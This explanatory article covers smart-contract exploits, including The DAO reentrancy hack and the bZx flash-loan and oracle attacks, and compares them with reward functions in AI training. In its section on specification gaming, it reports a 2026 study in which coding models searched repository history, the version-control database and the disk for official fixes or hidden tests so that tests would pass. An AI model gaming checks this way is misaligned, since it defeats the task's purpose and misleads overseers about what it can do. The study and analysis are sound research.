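# Smart Contract Exploits and What They Show About Incentives Written in Code

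## Smart contracts, decentralized finance and reward functions

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules when someone calls it. Nick Szabo coined the term and set out the idea in 1994, according to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a primer on the website of the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum put the idea into practice, and programmers have since used smart contracts to build exchanges, lenders and other financial services, known collectively as decentralized finance, or DeFi.

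A smart contract pays whoever meets its coded conditions, even if they do so in a way its designers never considered. An exploit uses a system in a way that its code permits but its designers did not intend, and takes value from others. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and accidents in decentralized finance, counted losses of at least $3.24 billion between April 2018 and April 2022.

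People who train learning systems have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward, which is often computed by code that somebody wrote. Agents sometimes find ways to increase the reward that defeat its purpose. Whether designers of reward code can learn from a decade of exploited contracts depends on how the two kinds of program work.

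### Blockchains, transactions and gas

A blockchain is a public database that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. The nodes add changes in batches called blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic reference to the one before it. *Technical intro to Ethereum* explains that changing an old block would therefore require changing every later one and getting the whole network to agree.

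Ethereum's database holds programs as well as balances, which makes it a shared computer. Its documentation page *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* describes the whole system as one function, Y(S, T) = S′. Here S is the current state (every account, balance and stored value), T is a set of new transactions, and S′ is the resulting state. The function is deterministic, so nodes that apply the same transactions to the same state reach the same result. A contract cannot look up a fact on the internet, because two nodes might get different answers and no longer agree on the state. A separate service has to supply outside facts, such as the dollar price of a coin.

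An account is either a user account or a contract account. A person controls a user account with a private key, which they use to sign transactions. A contract account has a balance, some storage and code, but no private key, and it acts only when a transaction reaches it, directly or through another contract.

A developer page also titled *Introduction to smart contracts* shows a short, complete contract that sells cupcakes. It is written in Solidity, the specialized language used for most contracts on Ethereum and compatible chains. The contract starts with a stock of 100 cupcakes. Its purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough stock remains, then records the cupcakes as the buyer's. The example also shows, presumably by accident, how code can differ from what its author intended. The network would run the contract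 as written, even though a buyer who sends 3 ETH for one cupcake gets no change, and the owner can never collect the takings because no function pays ether out.

One transaction can set off a long series of steps across many contracts. Ethereum treats the series as atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. A contract can revert everything the transaction has done so far by raising an error. The cupcake contract's two checks do this to protect the seller. Callers can also use reverts. *Clockwork Finance* (2021) points out that traders can write transactions that revert unless they yield the desired profit, so a failed attempt costs the trader only a fee. Atomicity also makes flash loans possible, which are uncollateralized loans that the borrower must repay within the same transaction.

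The fee pays for gas, the unit in which Ethereum meters every operation. *Gas and fees* gives 21,000 units for a plain transfer of ether, 22,100 for writing a number into a new storage slot, and 3 for putting a value on the short-lived working stack. The sender sets a gas limit in advance and pays a price per unit; at 12 billionths of an ether per unit, the plain transfer costs 0.000252 ETH. If a contract uses up its gas before finishing, the network reverts the changes and keeps the fee. Because of the limit, every contract call eventually stops, even one with an endless loop that would hang an ordinary computer.

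### Public code that is hard to change

Nodes need a contract's code and stored data to run it, so both are public. Anyone can call a contract or write a new one that calls it, without permission, which programmers call composability. The same openness lets anyone copy the chain's current state to a private machine and test transactions there, which Zhou and colleagues list among an attacker's capabilities. Failed transactions on the private copy cost no gas fees.

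A smart contract's code cannot be changed once it is on the chain. *Ethereum accounts* lists four fields in each account, and only the one that identifies the code cannot change. This protects users, because nobody can rewrite the rules after they have deposited their money, but it also means that developers who discover a flaw cannot correct it in place.

Many projects work around the restriction with a proxy, a pattern that *Upgrading smart contracts* describes. Users call the proxy, a contract that stores the data and the address of a second contract. The proxy runs the second contract's code on its own storage. To change the system's behavior, its managers deploy a new second contract and replace the address. Users then get different rules even though no deployed program has changed, so they have to trust whoever can change the address. Some projects delay changes so that users can leave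 first, but the delay also holds up urgent repairs. The exchange Uniswap instead built its core contracts so that no one can upgrade them, pause them or reverse a trade.

Every deployed contract has fixed code, but this is only partly true of the services people build from contracts. The distinction hardly matters in an attack that takes a few seconds, because a repair comes too late to recover the money.

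### Tokens and loans

A token is an entry in a table kept by the contract that issues it. The table records how many units each account owns, and a transfer lowers one account's balance and raises another's. *ERC-20 Token Standard* lists a common set of functions for such contracts, which Fabian Vogelsteller proposed in November 2015. One function transfers tokens, and another lets an owner approve a third party, often a contract, to spend up to a stated amount. Because tokens that follow the standard accept the same calls, an exchange can handle a token created after the exchange was written. WBTC, or wrapped bitcoin, is a token of this kind that represents bitcoin on Ethereum.

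The borrower in a smart contract loan may be an anonymous account that no court will pursue, so lenders ask for collateral worth more than the loan. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at 125% to 150% of the amount borrowed.

Aave's *Health Factor*, a help page from one of the large lenders, gives the example of a user who deposits $10,000 of ether and borrows $6,000. Aave applies a liquidation threshold of 80% to the ether. The health factor is the collateral times the threshold, divided by the debt, which here is 10,000 × 0.8 / 6,000, or about 1.33. If the factor falls below 1, the loan can be liquidated. With the debt unchanged, that happens once the ether is worth less than $7,500, a fall of more than 25%. Anyone may then repay debt on the loan and take collateral of equal value plus a bonus. They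 may repay up to half the debt if the factor is above 0.95 and both the debt and the collateral are worth at least $2,000, or all of it if the factor is 0.95 or lower.

The arithmetic protects depositors only if the price it uses is correct. If the contract values the collateral at twice its market price, a borrower can take out a loan larger than the collateral's real value and never repay it.

### The constant-product exchange

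A conventional exchange matches buyers' orders with sellers' orders. Keeping a long list of orders on a blockchain costs a lot of gas, so DeFi exchanges mostly use an automated market maker, a contract that sets prices by a formula based on the tokens in its pool. Depositors supply two kinds of token, and traders swap one kind for the other through the pool.

The best-known formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant: x · y = k. A trader who pays in an amount b of the second token receives an amount a of the first, such that (x − a)(y + b) = k. Solving for a gives a = x · b / (y + b).

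Qin and colleagues use the example of a pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, so k is 100 and the starting price is 1 ETH per WBTC. (This price keeps the arithmetic easy; a bitcoin costs many ether.) A buyer pays in 10 ETH, which brings the pool to 20 ETH. To keep k at 100, the pool's WBTC must fall to 5, so the buyer receives 5 WBTC at 2 ETH each, twice the starting price. The next buyer pays even more, because the price for a very small trade is the ratio of the reserves, which is now 20 to 5, or 4 ETH per WBTC.

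The price climbs steeply as a purchase takes more of the pool. Starting each time from 10 and 10, and ignoring fees:

| WBTC bought | ETH paid | Average price, ETH per WBTC | Pool's price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 990 | 100 | 10,000 |

A trader cannot buy the last coin at any price. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of Uniswap markets*, prove a general version of this. The sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product, so the pool always holds at least 2√k coins in total, here 20. This is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state a program can reach. It guarantees the number of coins but not their value. If one of the two tokens becomes worthless, traders will sell it into the pool for nearly all of the other, and the depositors will lose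 their money even though the invariant still holds.

Real pools charge a fee that the formula does not count, so the product, k, grows. With a 1% fee, the same 10 ETH would buy about 4.97 WBTC and leave k at roughly 100.5. Newer versions of Uniswap apply the formula within a price range that each depositor chooses.

The formula doesn't use the price of bitcoin in other markets, so it is traders who keep the pool's price in line with them. After the purchase above, anyone who can get WBTC elsewhere for 1 ETH can sell it to the pool for nearly 4 ETH, and these sales push the price back down. Angeris and colleagues show that once no such profit remains, the pool's price can differ from the outside market's only by about the size of the fee. Other traders can make this correction only between transactions. Within a single atomic transaction, a trader can move the price from 1 ETH to 4, do something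 else while it is at 4, and move it back before anyone else can trade. Without fees, the round trip costs nothing, because the 5 WBTC sell for exactly the 10 ETH the trader paid.

Both designs thus depend on strangers seeking profit. Aave needs them to close bad loans, and Uniswap needs them to keep its prices in line with other markets, but neither can limit access to those who help.

### Reward functions and specification gaming

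A reinforcement-learning agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward function maps each pair of state and action to a number, and training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward it can expect. Developers sometimes fit the reward function to human judgments and sometimes write it by hand as a program. Hand-written reward functions most resemble smart contracts.

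Either way, the function stands in for something that the developers cannot write down in full. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the function in use the proxy and the real objective the true reward, and defines reward hacking as a case in which the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. Skalse and colleagues proposed another test in 2022, paraphrased in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward. The first definition describes a fault in the code, which does no harm until some policy takes the overestimated action, just as a faulty line in a contract does no harm until somebody calls it.

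Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means meeting an objective as written while defeating its purpose. For example, developers train coding models on tasks from real software projects and reward them when the tests pass. The purpose is to produce a model that can work out a fix, but a model that finds an existing fix also passes the tests. Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that leading models often get the answer this way on hard problems. Gui then built an environment in which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's file database, then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.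 That would explain why they search even when there is nothing to find, but it is an inference from their behavior after training.

Smart contracts and reward functions are both fixed code that gives out rewards under set conditions, and both face something that searches for the largest reward. Contract failures are far better documented, with public records of the exact steps and the dollars lost. How much of this history can a designer of reward code use?

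The analogy between smart contracts and reward functions could fail in several ways. An attacker can read a contract and reason about it, whereas training may shift an agent toward an over-rewarded action without the agent ever seeing the code. A contract pays out of somebody's deposit, while a reward is only a number. Developers mostly can't change a deployed contract, but they can rewrite reward code before the next training run if they notice the fault. Depositors can see that their money is gone from a drained contract, but no one loses money when an agent is over-rewarded, and the agent's rising reward looks like progress on the developers' charts.

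## The DAO hack of 2016: what the code allowed and what its authors meant

In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $60 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The attacker called a public function in the fund's contract, and the contract paid out the same share of its money many times over. They did this without stealing a password or breaking any cryptography.

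DAO stands for decentralized autonomous organization. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance, so the fund had no managers. Slock.it, a company that hoped to develop smart locks with money from the fund, wrote the code. According to *Revisiting "The DAO"*, a history by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, the token sale ran from 30 April to 25 May 2016. It raised about 11.5 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up about 14% of all ether in existence.

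A contract's intended behavior is what its designers would want it to do in each situation, and its coded behavior is what the network will actually carry out. Two days after the attack, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that all theft or loss from smart contracts comes down to "differences between implementation and intent". If a contract's designers really wanted it to hand money to anyone who asked, taking the money would be accepting a gift. The DAO's designers wanted an investor to be able to leave only once, with one share.

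### How splitDAO paid the same share repeatedly

An investor could not simply exchange tokens for ether. To leave, they had to move their share into a new fund with the same code, called a child DAO, and withdraw it from there after a waiting period. A function named splitDAO made the move. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, went through its code, which did the following in order:

1. It calculated the caller's share of the fund, as the caller's tokens times the ether available for the split, divided by the total number of tokens.
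2. It sent that much ether to the child DAO, which issued new tokens to the caller.
3. It paid the caller any rewards due from the fund's earlier investments.
4. It reduced the total number of tokens and set the caller's balance to zero.

The flaw was that step 3 came before step 4. When a contract receives ether, it can run its own code, and the sender waits for that code to finish. The attacker collected the reward with a contract that responded to the payment by calling splitDAO again. Since the first call had not reached step 4, the DAO's records still showed the attacker's full balance, and the second call moved a second full share to the child DAO. The second call then paid a reward too, which set off a third call. Programmers use the term "reentrancy" for calling a contract again before its first call has finished updating its records.

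A simpler contract shows the same thing. Suppose it holds 100 ether for many depositors, 10 of it the attacker's, and its withdrawal function reads the caller's balance, pays that amount, and then sets the balance to zero. The attacker's contract calls back twice and then stops:

| Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Total paid to attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First call reads 10 and pays 10 | 10 | 10 |
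| Second call, made during the first payment, reads 10 and pays 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third call, made during the second payment, reads 10 and pays 10 | 10 | 30 |
| The third, second and first calls finish, each setting the balance to zero | 0 | 30 |

The attacker has 30 ether, 20 of which belonged to other people. The records look normal afterwards, with a balance of zero for someone who has withdrawn.

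The splitDAO function set the caller's token balance to zero at the end, which would have stopped the attack after one round. To avoid this, the attacker transferred their tokens to a second account while a payment was in progress, so the function zeroed a balance that was already empty. The attacker could then move the tokens back and start again. *Known Attacks*, a guide for programmers from Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips, describes this variant, in which the callback uses a different function from the one that made the payment. The attacker's share did not shrink as the fund emptied, because splitDAO calculated it from figures saved with the original split proposal.

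Setting the balance to zero before paying removes the flaw. If the simple contract reads the balance of 10, sets it to zero and then pays, the second call finds a balance of zero and pays nothing. Reitwiessner (2016) published this correction in *Smart Contract Security*, on Ethereum's official blog. The published version also restores the old balance if the payment fails, so that an honest user does not lose their claim.

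Reitwiessner also noted that Solidity had two ways to send ether. The ordinary one gave the recipient too little gas to make another payment, which incidentally blocked this kind of attack. The DAO paid rewards using the other, which passed along all the remaining gas.

Some contracts have to call strangers' code before they finish running. Buterin's example was an exchange that handles any token, so it has to call token contracts its developers have never seen. For such contracts he suggested a lock, a stored flag that makes the contract reject new calls until the current one is done. Ethereum could also have banned reentrancy for every contract, but he expected that to produce new surprises. The problem can also involve several contracts that share data, and then putting the lines of one function in the right order may not fix it.

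### A week of warnings

Reitwiessner's post appeared on 10 June 2016, a week before the attack. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a blog post published by Hacking Distributed on the day of the attack, reports that the security firm Least Authority had identified the problem before Reitwiessner's post, in an audit of Ethereum's virtual machine.

CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traces how the warning reached The DAO. A programmer pointed out the flaw in early June, and Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, wrote about it on his blog. Developers at another project, Maker, then successfully exploited the flaw in a test on their own contract. Eththrowa, a user of The DAO's forum, read about that test and found the same pattern in the code that paid The DAO's rewards. Slock.it posted a fix within about a day.

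On 12 June the fund's promoters announced that no money was at risk, an assurance that Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) recalled after the theft. The promoters reasoned that the faulty function had nothing to give away because the fund had not yet earned any rewards. But the attacker only needed the function to call their contract, which it did even when the payment was practically nothing, and the stolen money left through splitDAO.

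For the same reason, Slock.it's fix would not have prevented the attack. It made the reward function record a reward before paying it, which is the right order for that function. But splitDAO would still have called the reward function before clearing the investor's balance, and the revised function would still have called the recipient even when the payment was zero. A reviewer who checked the two functions separately could easily have approved both.

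The fix had not taken effect because the fund's roughly 23,000 voting members still had to approve it. The attacker had also followed the voting rules. A split required a week of debate, so the attacker's proposal, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", must have been open by 10 June at the latest. Anyone could have read it, but it looked like any other request to leave the fund.

People were still finding mistakes from that period ten years later. In early 2026, security volunteers rescued over 50 ether that had sat for a decade in an insecure contract connected with The DAO, according to Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it's the good guys*.

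### The waiting period, the rescue and the fork

The attack began on 17 June. The attacker moved the ether into a child DAO, which had the same waiting period as any other. In a notice that day, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Buterin (2016) estimated that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. He also advised programmers to keep the value in contracts below roughly $10 million until they had more experience with such bugs.

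Without the delay, the attacker could have sold the ether before anyone had agreed on what to do. But the delay had been one of the fund's drawbacks, because honest investors who wanted to leave also had to wait, in child DAOs with the same flaw, where the attacker could follow and rob them. Hacking Distributed calculated that converting a child DAO's holdings back into ether would take another 34 days after the first 27.

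A group of volunteers used the time to exploit the same flaw themselves. On 21 June they moved about 8.1 million ether, most of what remained in the fund, into child DAOs they controlled. BitMEX notes that they could also have attacked the attacker's child DAO. The attacker could have retaliated, and since both sides could automate their moves, the ether might have stayed locked forever.

Ethereum's developers proposed freezing the attacker's share with a soft fork, a change that makes nodes reject some transactions they used to accept. Nodes would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. On 28 June, Lange (2016) announced in *Security Alert* that the new software had a serious flaw. An attacker could slow the network and crowd out legitimate transactions by making nodes run long computations without paying for the gas. The developers dropped the plan.

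That left a hard fork, a change that older software does not accept, so everyone has to choose a version. Before the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that "no decision is the right one". The developers used an online vote to choose the default setting in their software. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the fork moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners, who then produced Ethereum's blocks, had followed the fork.

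Detrio (2017) explains in *EIP-779*, the technical record of the fork, that it moved the balances of a list of accounts by decree, which Ethereum's developers call an irregular state change. The fork did not erase any past transactions or change how contracts run, although Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback. After the fork, investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The refund contract's code, which Detrio reproduces, collects the tokens before sending the ether.

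By November 2017 investors had claimed about 97% of the refund. Some ether went to harder cases that people settled by hand, and part of it was forgotten for years. In early 2026 its custodians announced they would invest about 75,000 unclaimed ether and spend the returns on security work, as DL News reported in *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*.

A minority of miners kept running the old version, on which the attacker still had the money. That version became a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, with its own currency, ETC. An exchange listed ETC within three days, and the price of ETC reached a third of the price of ether. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains. The volunteers later set up a refund contract for the ETC they had rescued.

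Ethereum Classic still exists, and on a call for its tenth anniversary (Ethereum Classic, 2026), a participant named Istora argued that the fork had been unnecessary. The volunteers had already secured over 70% of the money, and Istora thought they would probably have recovered the rest by pursuing the attacker. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker withdrew the money from the child DAO in September 2016 and still holds about 3.36 million ETC. This doesn't show whether pursuit would have worked, because the volunteers had chosen not to continue it on that chain.

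### "Code is law"

The day after the attack, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. Morris (2016) quoted it in Fortune that morning as a letter from someone "claiming to be" the attacker, and nobody has shown that it was genuine. Its cryptographic signature was supposed to tie it to the attacker's account, but CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin had pointed out that the signature did not begin with a standard value. The letter's argument can be judged without knowing who wrote it.

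The letter, a copy of which appears in *Ethereum* (substance investor, 2016), a post to the nettime mailing list, bases its argument on the fund's published terms, which it quotes. Under those terms, the contract's code set out the whole agreement and prevailed over any description of the fund that differed from it. The letter argues that the attacker only called that code, in valid transactions that the network processed normally, and that a person who takes only what an agreement allows is not a thief. It concludes that nobody stole anything and that a fork would itself be a seizure of the attacker's property.

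The attacker clearly only called the code. Hacking Distributed, which had criticized the fund before the attack, questioned whether the word "hack" applied. The DAO had no written specification and hardly any comments in its code, so there was no official account of what it was supposed to do. The post suggested that if the attacker had lost money through their own mistake, the developers would happily have kept it and told them that this was how programmed money worked.

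Even without a specification, the authors' intent was fairly clear. The last lines of splitDAO set a departing investor's balance to zero, which is pointless unless each investor should collect only once. The letter's writer also appealed to intent, calling the extra payments an "intentional feature" for encouraging child DAOs, although intent would be irrelevant if the code alone decided.

The appeal to the terms is also weak because most investors had no way of knowing what they were agreeing to. The fund had 22,873 token-holding accounts, and few of the people behind them could have worked out from the source code what would happen when one call interrupted another. Slock.it had even asked the designer of Solidity to review the code, according to Hacking Distributed. Investors expected to be able to withdraw their ether at any time.

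Accepting the terms does not show that investors agreed to give their money to the first person who found a mistake. A defender of the attacker can fairly criticize them as incautious, because nobody had to invest and the terms included a plain-English warning against relying on descriptions.

The hard fork was a more practical answer. A contract's code has force only as long as the people who run the network apply its results, and in July 2016 most of them made an exception. If running the software is enough to settle who owns what, the forked software settled it too. Vice concluded more broadly that code alone cannot govern a social organization.

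The people who stayed with the old chain, Ethereum Classic, drew the opposite conclusion. In their declaration of independence, they adopted "Code is law" as a principle and asked who could decide what was right and wrong in a community with so many different laws and customs. Hacking Distributed raised the concern that smart contracts would be no better than paper ones if people could reverse them. These are reasons to fork rarely, but they don't do much to settle whether the attacker deserved the money. The fork proves that a large majority could take the money back, given a month's notice and a fund that held a seventh of the currency, but it doesn't prove that the attacker didn't deserve it.

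Courts have since considered versions of the same dispute, including in the prosecution over Mango Markets, where a trader had manipulated prices. In November 2026 a US judge acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud and money laundering, a year after a jury had deadlocked. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that the brothers had run an Ethereum validator, one of the computers that now produce blocks, and used it to take $25 million from automated trading programs. The ruling was narrower than that title suggests. According to *Judge Acquits Brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV Exploit Case* (Thompson, 2026), the judge found only that prosecutors had failed to prove wire fraud.

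Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that a man accused of taking $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance told a judge he had done nothing malicious with its code. By the time his case reached a jury, his lawyer was also arguing that the government could not show who had been at the keyboard, according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. This second defense does not depend on what the code allowed.

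### A bug or a bad rule

The reentrancy flaw was an implementation bug. The authors intended a sensible rule, one share for each departing investor, but wrote code that did something else. They could have fixed it by moving a few lines, without changing the rule.

The DAO also had bad rules that its code carried out correctly, so checking the code against the rules would not have revealed the problem. Investors who voted on a proposal, for or against, took a stake in the project if it passed, while those who abstained did not. Someone who thought a project was worthless therefore did better to abstain than to vote no, and the count would make the project look more popular than it was.

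Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), published three weeks before the attack, describes another example. An investor who split off was supposed to be alone in the child DAO, where they could propose paying themselves all of its funds and approve the proposal with 100% of the vote. But splits were public, and the rules let other token holders join them, so a hostile investor could follow the first one into the child DAO, and a unanimous vote was no longer guaranteed. The code's authors meant to let people join a split but had not considered who might want to.

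Buterin's list of known contract failures includes The DAO twice, under reentrancy and under "game-theoretic weaknesses". He noted that people disagreed about whether the latter were even bugs. The disagreement is understandable, because the waiting period that trapped investors also made the rescue possible.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Someone who knows the intended rule can find a bug by comparing the code with it, and can sometimes prove that the two agree. Buterin thought programmers could prove specific properties, such as that participants can always get their money out if they all cooperate. He did not think anyone could prove a contract fair, because people can't write down everything they mean by fairness, and a long enough list of requirements might have its own bugs.

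He took this point from research on AI safety. It argues that people's values are too complex to state in full, so any written objective leaves out some cases, and a powerful enough AI would search through all of them. The tests that coding models pass by looking up the official fix are bad rules in this sense. They run exactly as written, so debugging them would not change the result.

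## Exploits as optimization problems, from flash loans to AI agents

The DAO's attacker exploited one faulty function by calling it many times. Many later attacks on DeFi use several contracts in a single transaction, so the attacker has to choose the order of the calls and an amount for each one. Qin and colleagues expressed this choice as an optimization problem that a computer can solve.

Their model treats every function an attacker might call as a rule that turns one state of the blockchain into the next. Let S₀ be the state before the attack, pᵢ the amount the attacker chooses at step i, and Tᵢ the rule for that step. Then

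Sᵢ = Tᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁; pᵢ)

and the attacker's problem is to

maximize O(S₀; S_N) over p₁, …, p_N, subject to Cᵢ(Sᵢ; pᵢ) for every i from 1 to N.

O is the profit, usually the increase in the attacker's balance between the first state and the last. The constraints C come from the blockchain and the contracts. No balance can fall below zero, nobody can borrow more than a lender holds, and the borrower must repay a flash loan before the transaction ends. Since the state is public and the rules are deterministic, an attacker can calculate every intermediate result in advance. What the contracts' designers wanted affects the answer only where somebody coded it as a constraint.

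The full problem is to find a sequence of calls and choose the amounts. Qin and colleagues automated only the choice of amounts and took the sequences from past attacks. Finding a sequence is harder because the number of possibilities multiplies with each call. An attacker with 100 functions to choose from has ten billion possible sequences of five calls.

### Loans that last for one transaction

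The start-up Marble proposed flash loans in July 2018, according to *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021), a study of early flash loan attacks. The borrower writes a contract that uses the money. The lender's contract transfers the tokens, lets the borrower's contract run, and then checks that the loan has been repaid. If it has not, the lender's contract reverts the whole transaction, including the loan.

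A lender who cannot lose money to a default has no reason to ask for collateral or limit the size of the loan. By September 2020 anyone could borrow more than $1 billion from Aave without collateral. Aave charged 0.09% and Uniswap 0.3%, while the exchange dYdX charged practically nothing.

Most borrowers had ordinary uses for the money. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, mainly for liquidating bad loans and for arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between two markets. In July 2020, for example, a trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The trader swapped it for another dollar token in one pool, swapped it back in a second pool at a slightly different rate, and kept 16,182 USDC after repaying the loan.

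A flash loan removes an attacker's need for capital. Moving a price used to require enough money of one's own, which could be lost if the plan failed. With a flash loan, a failed plan reverts and costs the attacker only the gas. Some risk remains if the plan leaves the attacker with a debt or a holding after the transaction ends, as happened in the first large attack of this kind.

### The first bZx attack

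bZx was a lending service that also offered margin trading, in which a customer bets on a price mostly with borrowed money. On 15 February 2020 an attacker sent a transaction that did the following:

1. It borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX as a flash loan.
2. It deposited 5,500 ETH with another lender, Compound, and borrowed 112 WBTC against it.
3. It deposited 1,300 ETH with bZx and bet, with fivefold leverage, that ether would fall against bitcoin. To place the bet, bZx added 4,337.62 ETH of its lenders' money and sold the whole 5,637.62 ETH for WBTC on Uniswap.
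4. It sold the 112 WBTC from Compound to the same Uniswap pool for 6,871.41 ETH.
5. It repaid the flash loan.

The attack depended on the third step. The Uniswap pool held only 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, which made the price 36.55 ETH per WBTC. bZx sold the pool twice as much ether as the pool already held and got 51.35 WBTC, at an average of 109.79 ETH each. The attacker then sold WBTC into the pool at an average of 61.35 ETH, well above the price elsewhere.

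The attacker had left 3,200 ETH of the loan unspent. This and the proceeds of step 4 totaled 10,071.41 ETH, which left 71.41 ETH after repayment. Most of the profit was still at Compound, where 5,500 ETH secured a debt of 112 WBTC. Over the next two days, the attacker bought back 112 WBTC in small amounts for a total of 4,377.72 ETH, repaid the debt, and recovered the collateral. The total profit was 71.41 + 5,500 − 4,377.72 = 1,193.69 ETH.

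Qin and colleagues value this at $350,000, but at their ether price of $264.71 it comes to about $316,000. Cao and colleagues reconstructed the same attack and arrived at 1,244 ETH, or $330,000. They also found that liquidators had closed part of the attacker's Compound loan in 18 transactions. Bitcoin had risen in price while the attacker still owed it, and atomicity could not remove that risk because this part of the plan took two days.

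bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ETH, nearly twice what the attacker gained. Much of the rest was left in the Uniswap pool, where WBTC now cost only 11.50 ETH and the next trader could buy it for less than a third of its market price.

bZx's designers had foreseen that a customer's position might be worth less than the debt behind it, and the code contained a check that should have rejected the trade. Because of a mistake elsewhere in the code, the check did not run. This was an implementation bug, like the one in The DAO.

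### The second bZx attack

Three days later an attacker took more from bZx in a single transaction. This time the target was its lending business, which accepted a token called sUSD as collateral for loans of ether. One sUSD is meant to be worth a dollar. bZx valued sUSD using its price on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. A price oracle is any source from which a contract reads a price.

| Step | Change in attacker's ETH | ETH held afterwards |
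|---|---|---|
| Take a flash loan from bZx | +7,500 | 7,500 |
| Buy sUSD on Uniswap | −540 | 6,960 |
| Buy sUSD on Kyber | −360 | 6,600 |
| Buy sUSD from Synthetix, its issuer | −3,517.86 | 3,082.14 |
| Deposit all the sUSD with bZx and borrow ether | +6,799.27 | 9,881.41 |
| Repay the flash loan | −7,500 | 2,381.41 |

One ETH normally bought about 268 sUSD. The attacker's purchases on Uniswap and Kyber pushed this down to between 106 and 109 on both exchanges, so bZx valued each sUSD at about two and a half times its real value. The attacker bought most of the collateral from Synthetix, which still sold sUSD at the ordinary price. They deposited about 1.1 million sUSD in total, worth 4,099 ETH at market prices, and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it. They had no reason to repay, and bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH. The attacker paid $118.79 in gas, and Qin and colleagues put the profit at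 $634,900.

The constant-product formula explains why 540 ETH raised the price of sUSD so much. With x ether and y sUSD in the pool, and their product k held constant, the price of sUSD, x/y, equals x²/k, so it grows with the square of the ether. The attacker raised the pool's ether from about 880 to 1,420, a factor of 1.61, which multiplied the price by about 2.6. The higher price then applied to all the attacker's sUSD, including the 86% bought from Synthetix at the ordinary price.

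In this attack, the contract read the prices it was designed to read and lent the amount they justified, without skipping a check. The rule was bad because it let a borrower briefly set the value of their own collateral, which was long enough for an attack using a flash loan.

### What better amounts would have earned

Qin and colleagues used a standard numerical optimizer to search for the most profitable amounts in both sequences. The optimizer took an average of 6.1 milliseconds for the first attack and 12.9 for the second.

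| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts the attacker chose, in ETH | 5,500 and 1,300 | 540, 360 and 3,517.86 |
| Amounts the optimizer chose, in ETH | 2,470.08 and 1,456.23 | 898.58, 546.80 and 3,517.86 |
| Attacker's profit, in ETH | 1,193.69 | 2,381.41 |
| Optimizer's profit, in ETH | 2,778.94 | 6,323.93 |
| Optimizer's profit as the paper states it in dollars | $829,500 | $1.1 million |

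The $1.1 million figure is hard to reconcile with the others. At the paper's price of $282.91 per ether, 6,323.93 ETH was worth almost $1.8 million. The increase over the real attack was about $1.1 million.

The optimizer worked on a simplified model, so Qin and colleagues also ran the improved attacks on private copies of the chain. In the first attack, the real contracts rejected the optimizer's second amount and accepted at most 1,344 ETH. With that limit, the flash-loan transaction alone earned 1,958 ETH instead of 71. The improved second attack earned 6,262 ETH but used 11.3 million units of gas, more than a block could hold in February 2020. A version that used less than 10 million earned 4,167 ETH, 75% more than the attacker got.

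Cao and colleagues criticize the first calculation because it uses a bitcoin price from after the attack, which the attacker could not have known. Counting only the profit that was predictable when the transaction ran, they found that the attacker made 1,446 ETH and could have made 2,914. The objection is fair, but the possible profit is still about double what the attacker made. They also found that the attacker had little room for error. Of the 6,800 ETH the attacker used, between 5,344 and 5,523 had to go to Compound, or the transaction would have reverted.

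The attackers had done the difficult part, finding a profitable sequence that nobody had blocked, but they chose the amounts badly. Most of their amounts are round numbers, as if they had tried a few on a private copy and stopped when something worked. The exception is the 3,517.86 ETH, which bought all the sUSD that Synthetix would sell. The optimizer chose the same amount. Two attacks are a small sample, but they suggest that attackers can take much less than the sum at risk.

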